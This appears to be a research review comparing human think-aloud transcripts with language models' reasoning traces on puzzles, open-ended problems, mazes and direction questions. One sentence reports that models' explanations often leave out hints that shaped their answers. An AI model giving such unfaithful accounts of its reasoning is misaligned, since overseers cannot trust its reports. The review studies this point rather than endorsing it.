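Comparing the reasons for mistakes requires a record of how people reach their answers. The nearest human equivalent of a reasoning trace is a transcript of a person thinking aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust these reports, and their arguments partly apply to models' traces.

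From 1980 onward, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the case for thinking aloud. They argued that reports are most informative when people say what currently has their attention, such as the numbers they are adding. Putting a mental image into words takes extra time but need not change how someone solves the problem. Asking people to explain or justify themselves is riskier, because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Reports made afterward are also weaker evidence, since people may fill gaps in memory with a plausible story. Even a good report is incomplete, because well-practiced steps can happen too quickly to mention.

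Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Turpin and colleagues, among others, have found a similar pattern in models, whose explanations often omit hints that influenced their answers.

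These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had chosen something, while Ericsson and Simon recommended recording what people were thinking about as they worked. Someone may accurately report every number in a calculation and still not know why they tried multiplication first.

#### 640 people playing the Game of 24

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking aloud changes performance. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and had another 60 play without being asked to speak. On the same problems, the people thinking aloud solved 49% and the others solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud made people about 6% slower, but the same problems were hard for both groups. They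 cite an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, converted the transcripts into maps of the calculations each player tried. Its maps agreed less with those of two human coders than the coders' maps agreed with each other. But the coders took more than eight hours to map 50 attempts, while Claude mapped nearly 5,000 in under two hours.

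The clearest human error was failing to try division when a problem required it, as with 1, 3, 4 and 6, which make 24 only as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Players succeeded 20% of the time on these problems and 59% of the time on others. Of those who failed on the division problems, 47% never tried division aloud. Every calculation in such an attempt could be correct, so searching for the first false step would miss the error.

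The study used models only to process the transcripts. Giving reasoning models the same problems and mapping their traces the same way would show whether they also neglect division.

Transcripts like these contain information that answers alone lack. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), a program searched for mathematical models of how people make decisions. The models it found predicted behavior better when the program had people's spoken thoughts as well as their choices.

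#### Where the comparison with traces holds

People's spoken reasoning and models' chains of thought are both more reliable about intermediate results than about motives. A player who says "six times four" is probably working with those numbers, and a model in a long maze probably uses the position it writes down.

The comparison doesn't extend to the role of words in reasoning. People playing the Game of 24 did about as well without speaking, so their speech was mostly a by-product of thinking. A model that can't reach the answer without its chain of thought depends on the text much more.

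Models also differ from people in their training, which includes a vast amount of polished human writing, so they can write smoothly even when their reasoning is confused. People thinking aloud have to speak while solving the problem, so they hesitate and leave sentences half-finished. A smooth trace is therefore weaker evidence of clear thinking than smooth speech.

### How wrong traces differ from wrong speech

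*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) is the largest direct comparison. Its latest version covers 1,346 spoken human traces and 450 written traces from 15 models, all on the same 30 problems. Ten were story problems with a clear method, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. The set included no mazes or logic puzzles.

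GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 "cognitive elements", such as checking a step or working backward from the goal. A score of 0 means the element is absent, and 2 means it is clearly present. The averages below are adjusted for trace length.

| Element | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
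| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people went wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent. They also talked more about their own limits, and some said they were not good at this kind of problem. Models' wrong traces contained much less checking than their right ones but were almost as coherent, so someone used to judging human reasoning could easily trust them.

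Models most often began their traces by working toward a solution. On the diagnosis problems and open-ended cases, people most often began by picking out the relevant facts, as did models in their more successful traces. As problems became more open-ended, people focused slightly more on their goals, while models focused less on theirs.

These differences are less certain for two reasons. The first is that people failed far more often. The averages imply that about 62% of the human traces ended in a wrong answer, compared with roughly 20% of the models' traces (about 90). The models' failures may therefore have come from a different mix of problems than people's did. If most of the models' failures were on open-ended cases, where models check less anyway, their wrong traces would contain less checking even if checking made no difference to the answer.

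The other is that GPT-4.1 was comparing transcribed speech with text that looked edited, and it may have mistaken broken sentences for faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people don't say practiced steps aloud, which could explain why 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Two exceptions were awareness of one's own abilities and awareness of the situation, which people expressed more often even though they said less overall.

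Li and colleagues then told models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. This raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 5.3 percentage points overall and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, while the weakest models lost 3.6 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and, for questions without a checkable answer, the reference answers that the grader used. Some of the improvement on dilemmas could therefore come from answers becoming more like Claude's.

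#### Models that imitate students

A model asked to sound like a struggling person doesn't necessarily reproduce that person's errors. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) gave GPT-4.1 something a chemistry student had said while solving a problem, and asked it to act as a novice and produce the next remark. They compared the model's remarks with 630 real ones from ten students.

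When imitating students, the model was too coherent and said too much. After a student said only "Two atoms", it gave a complete solution. Each of its remarks also followed the previous one more closely than the students' remarks did. This difference doubled when the prompt included more about the problem, so the added context did not make the imitation more realistic.

GPT-4.1 was also too optimistic about the students. They got about 36% of their steps right, but its average estimate of their chance of success was 69%, and this rose to 83% with more context.

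GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and in these remarks it was imitating a confused student, not working through the problem itself. The prompt was also deliberately short, and a more detailed description of the mistakes novices make might have helped. Still, the results are a reason not to substitute a model's imitation of a confused student for human data.

### Mazes and directions

Few studies directly compare models and people on navigation, and most of those measure something other than errors. In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 17 people in a virtual version of a branching maze that mice had explored in an earlier study. The people could see only a short distance ahead, to match mice running in the dark. People collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour, and mice collected 18.6. About 30% of each group showed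 a sudden insight and then moved through the maze much more efficiently.

The researchers then gave o1-mini a text description of its immediate surroundings, and it collected no rewards. When they added its coordinates and the direction it was facing, it collected a few within 600 steps, still below the average for people and mice. The improvement suggests that part of its difficulty was keeping track of its own position. People and mice seemed to do this without help, since both returned home faster than they had reached the reward, even on their first trip.

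This study compares performance and learning, so it bears on the first kind of likeness, not on whether people and models make the same wrong turns. It also covers only one model, from 2024. Wall following is the closest it comes to a shared mistake. Some people followed walls because they had heard that this solves mazes, and it slowed them down. Van Noesel used a keyword search to look for the same rule in Gemini's traces.

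In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) compared which correct routes 521 people and three newer models chose in mazes with several equally short ones. Their score for variety ranges from 0, for always choosing the same route, to 1, for choosing all of them equally often.

| | Variety of routes |
|---|---|
| People | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.49 |
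| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.39 |

People's routes were more varied, but this compares many people with one model answering the same puzzle 100 times. A single person might also keep choosing the same route. The study also leaves out wrong answers. If people and models prefer different correct routes, they may search differently and so might make mistakes in different places, but testing this would require a study of failures. Rodríguez Salgado similarly contrasts models that list paths step by step with people who trace them by eye, also without comparing their errors.

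The best matched data on spatial errors come from questions about directions rather than mazes. Studdiford and Lupyan asked, for example, where a painting is if it is north of Ali and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, because turning doesn't move either of them. The table shows how often people answered such questions correctly.

| Type of direction | Nearby objects | Distant places |
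|---|---|---|
| North, south, east or west | 58% | 64% |
| In front, behind, left or right | 67% | 75% |

Gemma 4 12B also did better with distant places on both types of question, and so did the models on average. (Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that people did better with nearby objects on the second type, but their averages show the reverse.) The direction questions each involve a single turn, so they don't show whether people would mix up rows, columns and corners over a long route, as R1 did in SPaRC.

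There appear to be few records of both people's and models' wrong moves in the same mazes. People rarely fail on puzzles such as SPaRC's, which leaves few human errors to compare with the models'. Einarsson recorded how often models hit walls and turned back in MazeEval. Claude Opus 4's backtracking moves rose from 6.8 in 5×5 mazes to 68.6 in 12×12 mazes, but the benchmark has no human runs.

A matched study would need mazes that people sometimes get wrong, perhaps because they can see only one cell at a time. Both groups would receive the same information, and a simulator would record the first wrong move in each attempt. Some mistakes would match by chance. If a person and a model each chose at random between two wrong branches at a junction, they would choose the same one half the time.

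Even if models and people make the same wrong turns much more often than they would by chance, they may do so for different reasons. Suppose both tend to take the branch that points toward the goal. A researcher could move the goal to the other side of the maze and see whether both now prefer a different branch. If only the people do, the original wrong turns had different causes.
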